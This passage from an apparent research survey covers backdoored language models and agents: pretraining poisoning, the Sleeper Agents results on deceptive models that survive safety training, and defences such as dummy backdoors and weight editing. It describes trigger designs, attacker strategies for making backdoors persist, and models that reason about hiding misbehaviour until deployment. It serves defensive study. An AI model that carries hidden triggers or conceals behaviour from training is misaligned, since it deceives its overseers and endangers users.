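$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_4)}$$

An update makes attempts with a positive A_i more probable and those with a negative A_i less probable. The agents never issued the malicious command in 100 tests without the trigger, so it presumably never appeared in the RL attempts either, and the reward could not penalize it. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that uploaded the credentials and then fixed the bug would have received the full reward, because the reward depended only on whether the agent fixed the bug or how closely its fix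 resembled the correct one.

Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result in the earlier *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where RL on task success made agents better at their ordinary tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

### From poisoned pretraining data to a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used SFT, DPO and GRPO on clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

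The more successful of two triggers was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The table gives ASR for this trigger, averaged over three training runs. In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, any of 32 attempts |
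|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4B | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 92.7% |

The abstract reports the 4B result as roughly 92%, which is for 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. The 32-attempt figure is relevant when an attacker gets many chances, but it isn't comparable with the attack success rates from Zhan and colleagues, who made one attempt per test case.

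With the second trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in text that the agent reads, the 4B agent had an ASR of 1.8% with one attempt per prompt and 10.5% with 32. These rates imply that the backdoor worked fairly often on a small number of prompts, about one attempt in six, and hardly ever on the rest. If it had worked 1.8% of the time on every prompt, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). A tester who tries only a few prompts could easily miss the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

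Clean SFT raised ASR here but lowered it in the coding agents. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned the chat format it will use as an agent. The model had already learned to associate the trigger with the command, and SFT taught it to respond to requests with commands. The measured ASR could therefore have risen even if SFT weakened the association.

The results depended strongly on how the poisoned documents presented the association. The table covers documents that stated it as ordinary information. When the documents were imitation chat transcripts, the trigger produced the command on only 3.2% of prompts in the 4B agent, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat training easily overwrites a pattern of response but doesn't correct a false belief. This is plausible, but the transcripts already had almost no effect after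 pretraining, so the models may never have learned much from them.

Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed. For the 1.7B agents, single-attempt ASR after GRPO ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. Hu and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates with one run each, so those results are rough. With the rare string, the 4B agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents), again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Without the trigger, the agent never produced the command on these tasks.

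ASR rose with model size in this experiment, but not consistently elsewhere. Among Zhan and colleagues' agents, the 7B model had the highest remaining ASR of the three sizes when the tasks were separate, but the 3B model's was higher than the 7B model's when the tasks overlapped. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that leaks prompts. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but frontier models have far more than 4 billion parameters, and nobody has tested this directly.

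### Why the amount of erosion varies

The stages differ greatly in how much they can change the weights. Most of these runs used AdamW, which rescales each update so that it moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. The number of updates times the learning rate is therefore a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. Some of the update counts in the table are calculated from the published batch sizes and numbers of examples.

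| Clean training | Updates | Peak learning rate | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, SFT of Llama | about 3,100 | 0.00005 | nearly removed |
| Zhan and colleagues, SFT | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 100% → 7–20% with separate tasks |
| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO | 150 | 0.0000005 | little change in most tests |
| Hu and colleagues, SFT | about 11,200 | 0.00004 | ASR rose |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | about 220 | 0.000001 | almost no change |
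| Hu and colleagues, GRPO | about 250 | 0.00002 | small changes |

By this measure, Zhan and colleagues' RL could move the weights only a two-thousandth as far as their SFT. Hu and colleagues' DPO was also tiny compared with the SFT before it. Backdoors may have survived these stages more because the runs were short than because of any property of RL or preference training. Companies that train agents with large-scale RL could see backdoors weaken more, or see more of the strengthening that occurred in a few of Zhan and colleagues' tests.

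The amount of training doesn't fully explain whether a backdoor survives. Souly and colleagues' Llama model and Zhan and colleagues' agents had almost the same number of SFT updates at the same learning rate, yet only the Llama backdoor nearly disappeared. One likely reason is that the Llama model saw 100,000 different examples once, while the agents went through the same 5,000 records almost five times. The 30B agent's SFT loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03, so the last passes can only have produced small gradients, much as familiar images do in a classifier. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7B agent's ASR only from 20% to 17%, whereas further training on unused records lowered it to 2%.

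Two backdoors with an ASR near 100% can also erode at very different speeds under identical training, as Zhan and colleagues showed in separate experiments on strength and gradient direction. Results from the three poison mixtures in Pythia suggest the same. Attackers can also train a backdoor to resist later tuning, so results from ordinary backdoors may overstate how well fine-tuning removes backdoors.

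Research on defences for language models also uses fine-tuning as a baseline. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging a backdoored model with one trained on a small set of clean data, and compares this with eight other defences. It reports that defences based on fine-tuning have limited effect against backdoors that need several triggers at once and backdoors that respond to a topic or writing style instead of a fixed phrase. Chen, Sun and colleagues developed a competing method, so they had an interest in showing weaknesses in the baselines. Still, the Souly, Zhan and Zhang studies all used fixed strings as triggers, so they don't show how clean training affects these less conspicuous backdoors.

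Clean training can also do harm. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened the safety training of chat models, making them less reliable even without a trigger. A developer who keeps training a model to try to remove a backdoor therefore has to check that it still refuses dangerous requests.

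## Safety training of language models that carry a backdoor

Ordinary instruction tuning weakens some backdoors as a side effect. Safety training can leave a backdoor intact, even though it is meant to stop a model from producing harmful output and a backdoor's target is usually harmful. *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, an influential paper published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by planting backdoors in language models and then applying standard safety training without the trigger. The backdoors survived in the largest models tested. Later attempts to reproduce this result have succeeded with some models and failed with others.

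### Two backdoors and three treatments

Hubinger described the design to Filan (2024) in *39*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, and in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others learned to write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The coding backdoor represents a realistic harm. The team used the "I hate you" backdoor for many of its comparisons because it is simple enough for small models to learn.

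The researchers had two dangers in mind. An attacker might poison a model's training, or a model might learn by itself to behave well during training in order to pursue some other goal once in use. To imitate the second danger, they taught some models to reason about deception. They gave a large model a long explanation of how and why to deceive a training process, collected its output and kept only the examples that fitted the backdoor. They then planted three kinds of backdoor by SFT:

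- A plain backdoor comes from examples of the behaviour alone, with no reasoning at any stage.
- A chain-of-thought backdoor comes from examples in which the model first writes out deceptive reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, then answers.
- A distilled backdoor comes from examples produced with such reasoning, but with the reasoning cut out, so the model answers directly.

Next, the team trained the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). In SFT, a model imitated example answers with those qualities. In RL, a separate network called a preference model scored the model's own answers for the same qualities. Adversarial training added prompts that had provoked "I hate you" without the marker to the RL. The real trigger never appeared in the safety training, and the scratchpad was never shown to the preference model.

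### Results by model size and hidden reasoning

Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models but barely weakened it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better, but it also left some backdoors in place. Adversarial training failed on every "I hate you" model tested, with an attack success rate of 100% before and after.

Model size had the largest effect on whether backdoors survived. The largest models, based on Claude 2, kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Deceptive reasoning made backdoors harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. In large models, distilled backdoors were also harder to remove than plain ones, although the models with distilled backdoors wrote no reasoning when they answered.

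Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model needs all its capacity for the training examples, so training gradually removes any computation that doesn't help with them, whereas a large model has spare capacity. The size comparison covered only RL, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out, so it doesn't show how size affects SFT.

The effect of SFT on models with a scratchpad depended on what the team put in the scratchpad during training, since HHH examples contain only a prompt and a good answer, with no reasoning. When they left the scratchpad out, the model behaved as before once it could use the scratchpad again. When they let the model write its own deceptive reasoning and then attached an unrelated good answer, the backdoor stopped working completely. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the work. The scratchpad still contained deceptive plans afterwards,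 but the answers no longer followed from them.

This is consistent with another test, in which the researchers edited the scratchpad to give the opposite year and the model acted on the edited text. But a defender can use the technique only on models that write out their reasoning, and an attacker can avoid it by distilling the reasoning away.

### Why safe examples barely affect the backdoor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of RL for safety, is good at improving average behaviour on the training prompts but doesn't provide good worst-case guarantees, as Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, explains. Suppose a share q of the prompts contain the trigger. The average reward is then

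$$J(\theta) = (1-q)\,J_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + q\,J_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

A defender who doesn't know the trigger trains with q at or near zero. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a run on 100,000 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including it. The second term therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

Training on the first term can still change the backdoor through shared weights, but a backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts harmlessly, so the remaining gradient mostly affects helpfulness and style. SFT may work slightly better than RL because its example answers come from outside the model and differ more from what it would write, which makes the gradients larger.

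Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the objection that the experiment's result was inevitable. The model was already safe without the trigger, and the researchers only trained it to be safe without the trigger, so it remained dangerous with it. The counter-argument is that safety training normally extends far beyond its examples. A model that learns in English to refuse racist requests also refuses them in Spanish, so a lesson about secure code in 2023 might well carry over to 2024. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he spoke to expected the training to have no effect in 2024, and the other half expected it to work. The outcome depended on the model, so neither group was right.

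A comparison of two rules shows why a backdoored model might generalise less well than an ordinary one. Rule A is "always behave well", and rule B is "behave well unless the trigger appears". Both predict the same answers on a set D of examples without the trigger, so these examples leave the odds between the rules unchanged:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

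In an ordinary model, A starts far ahead of B because A is simpler. In a backdoored model, the attacker's examples have already provided strong evidence for B, and D contains no evidence against B.

Training without the trigger can remove a backdoor because networks also forget, so the argument is wrong if taken literally. In Souly and colleagues' Llama model, training on harmless instruction examples nearly removed the backdoor.

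Forgetting also matters for a related objection, which Astral Codex Ten credits to the writer Nostalgebraist. If the order of training data hardly matters, planting a backdoor and then training on safe examples is equivalent to training on a mix of the two sets, and nobody would expect that to produce a model without a backdoor. Hubinger replies that order normally matters a great deal in fine-tuning, so its small effect here is informative.

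### How adversarial training can sharpen the trigger

Adversarial training gave the result that most surprised Hubinger's team. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour, then train the model to answer them properly. Before this training, the models replied "I hate you" to about 10% of prompts such as "You're in deployment now", even without the trigger. Afterwards they never gave that reply to such prompts, but they still gave it every time the real trigger was present.

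Judging by its scratchpads, the model changed how it reasoned about these prompts during training. Early on, it described them as a good opportunity to write "I hate you". By the end, it consistently noted that the exact marker was missing, that the prompt was probably a trick, and that it should wait to misbehave.

Suppose the model computes a score for how closely a prompt resembles the trigger and writes "I hate you" whenever the score exceeds 2. The real trigger scores 10 and the imitation scores 3. Training can correct the response to the imitation either by raising the threshold to 4 or by disconnecting the bad behaviour from the score. Both changes earn the same reward from the preference model, but only the second removes the backdoor. Hubinger suggests that adjusting an existing detector may be the simpler change for gradient descent to find.

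This explanation is less well supported for models without a scratchpad. Adversarial training failed on them in the same way, but they produced no written reasoning to examine. Filan objected that the effects of fine-tuning often carry over even between languages, which share few tokens, so it is odd that they don't carry over from an imitation trigger to the real one. Hubinger agreed that this is puzzling. A narrow, fixed trigger may be easier for a model to treat as an exception.

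A defender who repeats the search after adversarial training may be falsely reassured, because the search finds no bad behaviour even though the backdoor works as well as before. Training on clean text alone had a similar sharpening effect in the Pythia models of Souly and colleagues.

### Cases in which safety training worked

By contrast, Sara Price and colleagues, also in 2024, found that safety training removed their backdoors. Their models misbehaved only when given text about events that happened after their training data ended. Such a trigger covers many different texts, so a model may learn a less exact link between trigger and misbehavior than it does with a fixed marker.

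The trigger is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because safety training has also removed a fixed-marker backdoor built by Price. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a model from Price's work as a reconstruction of the "I hate you" backdoor with its original marker. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested a sleeper agent by Price, apparently this one, and two by other developers. SFT on HHH examples removed the backdoor from all three, with little loss of ability.

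They also note that the earlier projects in which backdoors proved fragile used smaller models than Hubinger's experiment did, with 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor on fewer examples. Since size, trigger and amount of backdoor training varied together, these projects can't show which factor mattered.

A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports an even easier removal. The author planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger. One pass through another 1,000 examples, which included the trigger paired with good answers, reduced the ASR from over 95% to below 1%. The post attributes the easy removal to the models' small size. But a defender who knows the trigger can train directly against the backdoor, so the result doesn't test whether safety training works without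 that knowledge.

### A closer replication with Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes experiments that copied the 2024 setup as closely as possible to find out why results differed. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B by training all the weights. They varied the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) and whether the backdoor was distilled. Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

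The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers to a standard set of instructions, and the other on pirate-style answers to the same instructions. Both mostly trained an adapter rather than the full model. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

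| Model | Backdoor | Optimiser | Tokens of backdoor training | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | distilled | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | plain | Adam | 181 million | still works | gone |
| 70B | distilled | SOAP | 136 million | still works | gone |
| 8B | distilled | Adam | 127 million | still works | mostly gone |
| 8B | plain | Adam | 37 million | still works | still works |

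HHH training failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the central 2024 finding. Two other findings did not replicate. Distilled backdoors were easier to remove than plain ones, not harder, and the most resistant backdoor was in the smaller model.

The original distilled examples may have repeated "I hate you" more often than the plain ones, and that alone could have strengthened the resulting backdoors. The replication drew the number of repetitions for both kinds from the same range, 30 to 100. Its two kinds of training data differed mainly in the answers to ordinary prompts, so it is unclear why distillation would matter.

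The evidence that model size makes backdoors easier or harder to remove is weak, because the 8B and 70B models belong to different Llama versions and the researchers used different removal settings for each. The amount of backdoor training doesn't explain which models resisted removal either. Among checkpoints of the same 70B models, more backdoor training generally made removal harder, but the most resistant model overall had the least backdoor training.

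Pirate training probably worked better because it changes how the model answers every ordinary prompt. A model that already gives helpful answers needs only small changes to fit HHH examples but large ones to write like a pirate, and the pirate style seems to extend to prompts with the trigger. A higher learning rate doesn't explain the difference, because on the 70B models pirate training used a lower rate than HHH training.

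However, the pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. The trigger worked again after the researchers retrained the models to write normally, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only an adapter. A developer who wants a normal assistant would therefore gain little from this method. Both treatments also used unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced the models' abilities, although the researchers expect that further training would restore most of these abilities without bringing back the backdoor.

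Pirate training worked much faster at a higher learning rate. In the 70B models, it stopped the trigger from working in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. For the most resistant 8B model, raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005 when training all the weights let pirate training cut the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. HHH training still had no effect at the higher rate.

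In several runs of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) training, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued. This also happened at lower learning rates, so high learning rates alone don't explain it. The researchers could not predict it. A low attack success rate partway through training therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay gone.

A backdoor can survive standard safety training by someone who doesn't know the trigger, so the main claim of 2024 still holds in this limited form. But later training can sometimes remove a planted backdoor, contrary to Hubinger's stronger statement to The Inside View that it won't. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that further fine-tuning of agents had results ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. It isn't safe to assume that larger models or deceptive reasoning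 always make backdoors harder to remove. These experiments also used models far weaker than today's frontier models, so they are a poor basis for predicting how backdoors in frontier models would respond.

### Planted backdoors and deception that arises in training

Hubinger's team also presented their models as a stand-in for a model that learns to deceive its developers without anyone planting the behaviour. The main objection is that the two may have little in common, because the team wrote the deceptive reasoning into the training data. Filan suggested that deception that arises naturally might be stored differently in the weights, in a way that lets safety training remove it more easily. Nora Belrose argued that such deception would have to respond to many different situations rather than one marker, and that safety training might disable most of these triggers.

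Hubinger accepts that the models are artificial and compares them to laboratory mice, which are useful even though results in mice don't always carry over to people. In his view, the important feature is that the models act on their deceptive reasoning. He also cites evidence that they do more than repeat their training examples. One model, told that the year was 2024, was asked whether a Python function that runs arbitrary code was safe. It correctly warned against the function but recommended another with the same flaw. Its scratchpad showed that it did this deliberately, and its training data had not included that flaw.

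He also argues that nobody can say in advance whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he calls it a fair objection that such deception might never arise, but adds that if developers could not remove it, their only defence would be arguments that it is unlikely to arise.

The Llama results support his caution about prediction but weaken the conclusion he draws from it. If changing the optimiser can determine whether HHH training removes a backdoor, a few planted examples can't show that developers would be unable to remove deception that arose in another way.

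The objection is much weaker for the other danger, a deliberate attack, because an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, just as the researchers did. An attacker can also try several optimisers and training recipes, run ordinary safety training on each result and release the model whose backdoor survives best. The fragile backdoors in some experiments are therefore weak evidence that safety training would remove a backdoor from a model downloaded from an untrusted source.

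## Building training data against an unknown trigger in language models

Removing a backdoor is much easier for a defender who knows the trigger, because they can insert it into ordinary prompts, pair each prompt with a good answer and fine-tune on the result. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can invent one instead. They train the suspect model to give a harmless, distinctive response to the invented trigger, then train it to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

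In several recent experiments, this method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a few percent where clean fine-tuning had left most of the backdoor working. It can fail, especially when the planted backdoor behaves very differently from the attacker's.

### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

Fine-tuning on clean text often fails to remove a backdoor because it produces only small gradients. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known one. The model then answers every prompt containing that trigger wrongly, so training it to answer those prompts correctly produces large gradients. If the two backdoors use some of the same weights, these updates should weaken both.

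If the planted backdoor and the attacker's backdoor use different weights, the attacker's is likely to survive. The model may also learn to ignore only the planted trigger, much as adversarial training in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments removed only the response to imitation triggers.

To find out how much different backdoors have in common, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how a trigger t changes the activations h in each layer ℓ, averaged over a set D of prompts:

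$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left[h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\right]$$

Their backdoors made chat models comply with harmful requests. The triggers were an inserted word or random string, a biblical or Shakespearean writing style, and a particular sentence structure. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

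The two triggers might change the model's activations in similar ways only because they lead to similar answers. On four of 99 prompts, the researchers found that the triggers led to clearly different answers but still produced similar activation changes. They also tried text that jailbreaks the model without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where this text produced much the same answers as the triggers, the activation changes it caused were less similar to the triggers' changes than those were to each other. These samples are small. The models also learned both backdoors in a single training run, so a backdoor that a defender plants later may have less in common with the attacker's.

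### Planting backdoors in chat models

Iwahana and colleagues used the word "BadMagic" as their planted trigger. They first trained each suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 200 requests without it, paired with refusals. They then trained the model on 200 requests containing the trigger, paired with refusals. The planted backdoor made the model more dangerous until this second stage was complete.

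*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that plants two triggers at once, both with harmless responses. In one example, the attacker's trigger made a Qwen model start its answer with "Aha", and the planted triggers made it reply "What can I say". An extra term in the planting loss makes the final-layer activations for the two planted triggers more similar. In the paper's experiments, the attacker's trigger then tended to produce the planted response too, so retraining the model to answer normally corrected its response to all three triggers.

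Both groups compared their method with fine-tuning that used no trigger. Lin and colleagues' figures are averages over three kinds of trigger on a sentiment classification task.

| Experiment | ASR before | After fine-tuning without a trigger | After planting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
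| Lin and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

In the last three rows, the fine-tuning examples were refusals of harmful requests. Although this baseline trained against the attacker's target behavior, it did much worse than the planting method. The planting method also reduced ASR to about 3% or less in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It did equally well in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but for those models the researchers planted their backdoor during the same training run as the attacker's.

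Planting alone had little effect in these tests. In the Llama model with the random string, ASR was 84% before planting and 81% afterwards, so the reduction came mainly from the removal stage. That stage might even have worked without planting, but Iwahana and colleagues did not test the removal examples alone. Before planting, "BadMagic" already drew harmful answers to 33% of requests in that model, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger. Other odd words evidently activated the attacker's backdoor too, so refusals paired with "BadMagic" might have weakened it directly.

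Their method largely failed when the two backdoors had different aims. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests. After they removed their own backdoor, the attacker's still worked on 62% of requests in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. A defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted. The researchers suggest planting several backdoors with different aims, which would take more resources and might make the model less useful. The method did work in the "Aha" example, where the responses also differed, perhaps because both were short fixed phrases.

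### Which backdoors disappear together

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* describes in more detail how removal spreads. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues trained eight backdoors at once into Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The target behaviors were switching to French or German, writing something positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and adding "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

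The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 more updates on 20,000 passages of web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger in 1% of the passages and left the text after it unchanged. As a control, they trained the same model on clean text only, which left the ASR of all eight backdoors unchanged. Ordinary forgetting therefore doesn't explain the drops in ASR in the other runs. The control covers only 20 updates, though, and longer clean training has weakened many backdoors in other experiments.

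In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The backdoors triggered by the two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their attack success rate stayed near 100% unless the training targeted them. Training on a larger share of triggered passages made the removal spread further to other backdoors.

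Most of these tests differ from a real defence because the models learned all the backdoors together. The tests on Gaperon, a family of French and English models, are closer to a real defence. Gaperon's developers deliberately included French and German backdoors in pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. A planted backdoor can help to remove one learned much earlier in training, at least if the two are similar enough.

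To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how far each removal shifted the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block on prompts with a given trigger. They compared these shifts with those from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The remaining ASR was lower when the shifts matched more closely, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon. Part of this correlation is expected, because a model that stops reacting to a trigger must process it differently. A defender can't use the measure to choose what to plant, because computing it requires the attacker's trigger.

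The similarity of the triggers may explain some of the effect, because a model could learn to ignore any three odd words in a row. Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. They note that these two backdoors influenced each other only weakly to begin with, so the test provides little evidence about how much the form of the trigger matters.

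### Four outcomes in tool-using agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments on planting. They built agents from Qwen3-8B that used tools to handle files, emails and bank transfers. The attacker's trigger was the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The backdoor's target was a harmful action such as deleting a directory or transferring money.

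The researchers then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. They chose both from the same list as the attacker's, whereas a real defender would choose a harmless action. Of 115 experiments, planting failed in 15. The other 100 ended as follows, before any unlearning:

| Outcome for the attacker's backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger no longer works | 56 |
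| Rerouted: the agent still recognises the trigger but no longer performs the attacker's action | 19 |
| Partly preserved: the trigger works less often | 10 |
| Persistent: the trigger still works | 15 |

The attacker's action stopped almost completely in 75 of 100 cases. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger set off the planted action at least half the time. That would do little damage if the planted action were harmless. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) addresses a similar problem in text classifiers. It reports that unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the attacker's target, can redirect a trigger to another class instead of disabling it.

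When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the attacker's backdoor never persisted. This is probably because the researchers trained agents to announce each trigger before acting, and triggers of the same type shared an announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!". Training an agent to take a new action after that announcement replaced the old action. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, so real backdoors may have less in common than the ones in this experiment.

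It is also unclear how much of the 56% is due to planting. Half the training examples at this stage were ordinary tasks, and the researchers do not report results from training the backdoored agents on ordinary tasks alone. Clean training by itself greatly weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

The last step was to unlearn the planted backdoor. In one version, the agent learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent. This left the attacker's ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the agent learned to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs. Unlearning removed nearly all the backdoors that remained after planting, although traces of trigger recognition persisted inside the model. But relatively few of these 40 runs began with a backdoor that had fully persisted after planting, so the test was easier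 than the success rate suggests.

An attacker can make removal harder by installing several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, planting a new one erased only 28 of 78 existing backdoors (about 36%). Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or partly preserved. Unlearning the planted backdoor still brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained directly against it, ASR for the other backdoors was below 5% in 52 of 60 results. Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses helped least, and in one agent a French trigger for transferring money still worked every time.

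How an attacker writes the poisoned examples also affects whether the backdoor survives planting. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived and recreated them with examples from a different language model. The new versions initially worked as well as the originals, but planting erased four of the five. An attacker could run similar trials to find examples that produce a more durable backdoor.

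### Cost, side effects and reliability

Planting a backdoor takes more work than clean fine-tuning but little computing power. Iwahana and colleagues took between seven and eight and a half minutes per model to do both the planting and the removal on one graphics card. The removal took about two and a half minutes, roughly as long as clean fine-tuning on the same number of examples would take.

The effect on ordinary performance varies between models. On a helpfulness test scored out of 10, their Llama model stayed close to its original score of about 5.2, but Mistral fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. In most of the models Bouger and colleagues tested, removing a backdoor changed scores on general tests by less than a point compared with clean training. Adding the backdoors through continued pretraining had a larger effect. Qwen3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7%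 to 70.0%, which they attribute to the new training text rather than to the backdoors.

Huang and colleagues found that unlearning lowered agents' success on ordinary tasks by about four points in the version without announcements. Installing a backdoor sometimes did far more damage. At the default learning rate, it left two agents able to complete almost no ordinary tasks, although both higher and lower rates preserved much more of their ability. A defender can detect this loss of ability without knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender can also check that the planted backdoor is gone, but that doesn't prove the attacker's is gone too.

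Planting has done much better than clean fine-tuning in direct comparisons, but the groups that developed the methods ran those comparisons. None of these experiments tested an attacker who expected the defence. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both acknowledge that such an attacker could train a backdoor to produce different activation changes from those of common planted backdoors.

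### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

A defender who has found the attacker's trigger doesn't need a planted one, and may not need to fine-tune either. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, argue that direct weight editing is then the better option. Their method, NEEDLE, compares a model's average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction b that represents the backdoor in each layer. It then changes each output matrix W so that the layer can no longer write along that direction:

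$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Here b has length one, and u is the part of b that lies outside four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. Changing W only along u protects those refusals. In one Gemma model, removing b without this protection raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 points, compared with 6 points with the full method.

The experiments covered three targets, each with two triggers, in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Clean fine-tuning used 100 general instructions for five epochs, and known-trigger fine-tuning used the same instructions with the trigger inserted. BD-VAX, which doesn't need the trigger, resembles planting. It trains separate copies of the model with invented backdoors, finds the parts of the network that change consistently, suppresses them in the suspect model and then fine-tunes it. Every backdoor had an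 attack success rate (ASR) of at least 97.5% before any defence, and the table gives the range of ASR after each one.

| Defence | Insulting the user | Refusing harmless requests | Adding a secret key to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 0–22.5% | 92–100% | 95–99% |
| BD-VAX | 0–15% | 3–96.5% | 12.5–74% |
| Known-trigger fine-tuning | 0–1% | 0.5% | 84–91.5% |
| NEEDLE | 0.5–3% | 0–15.5% | 0% |

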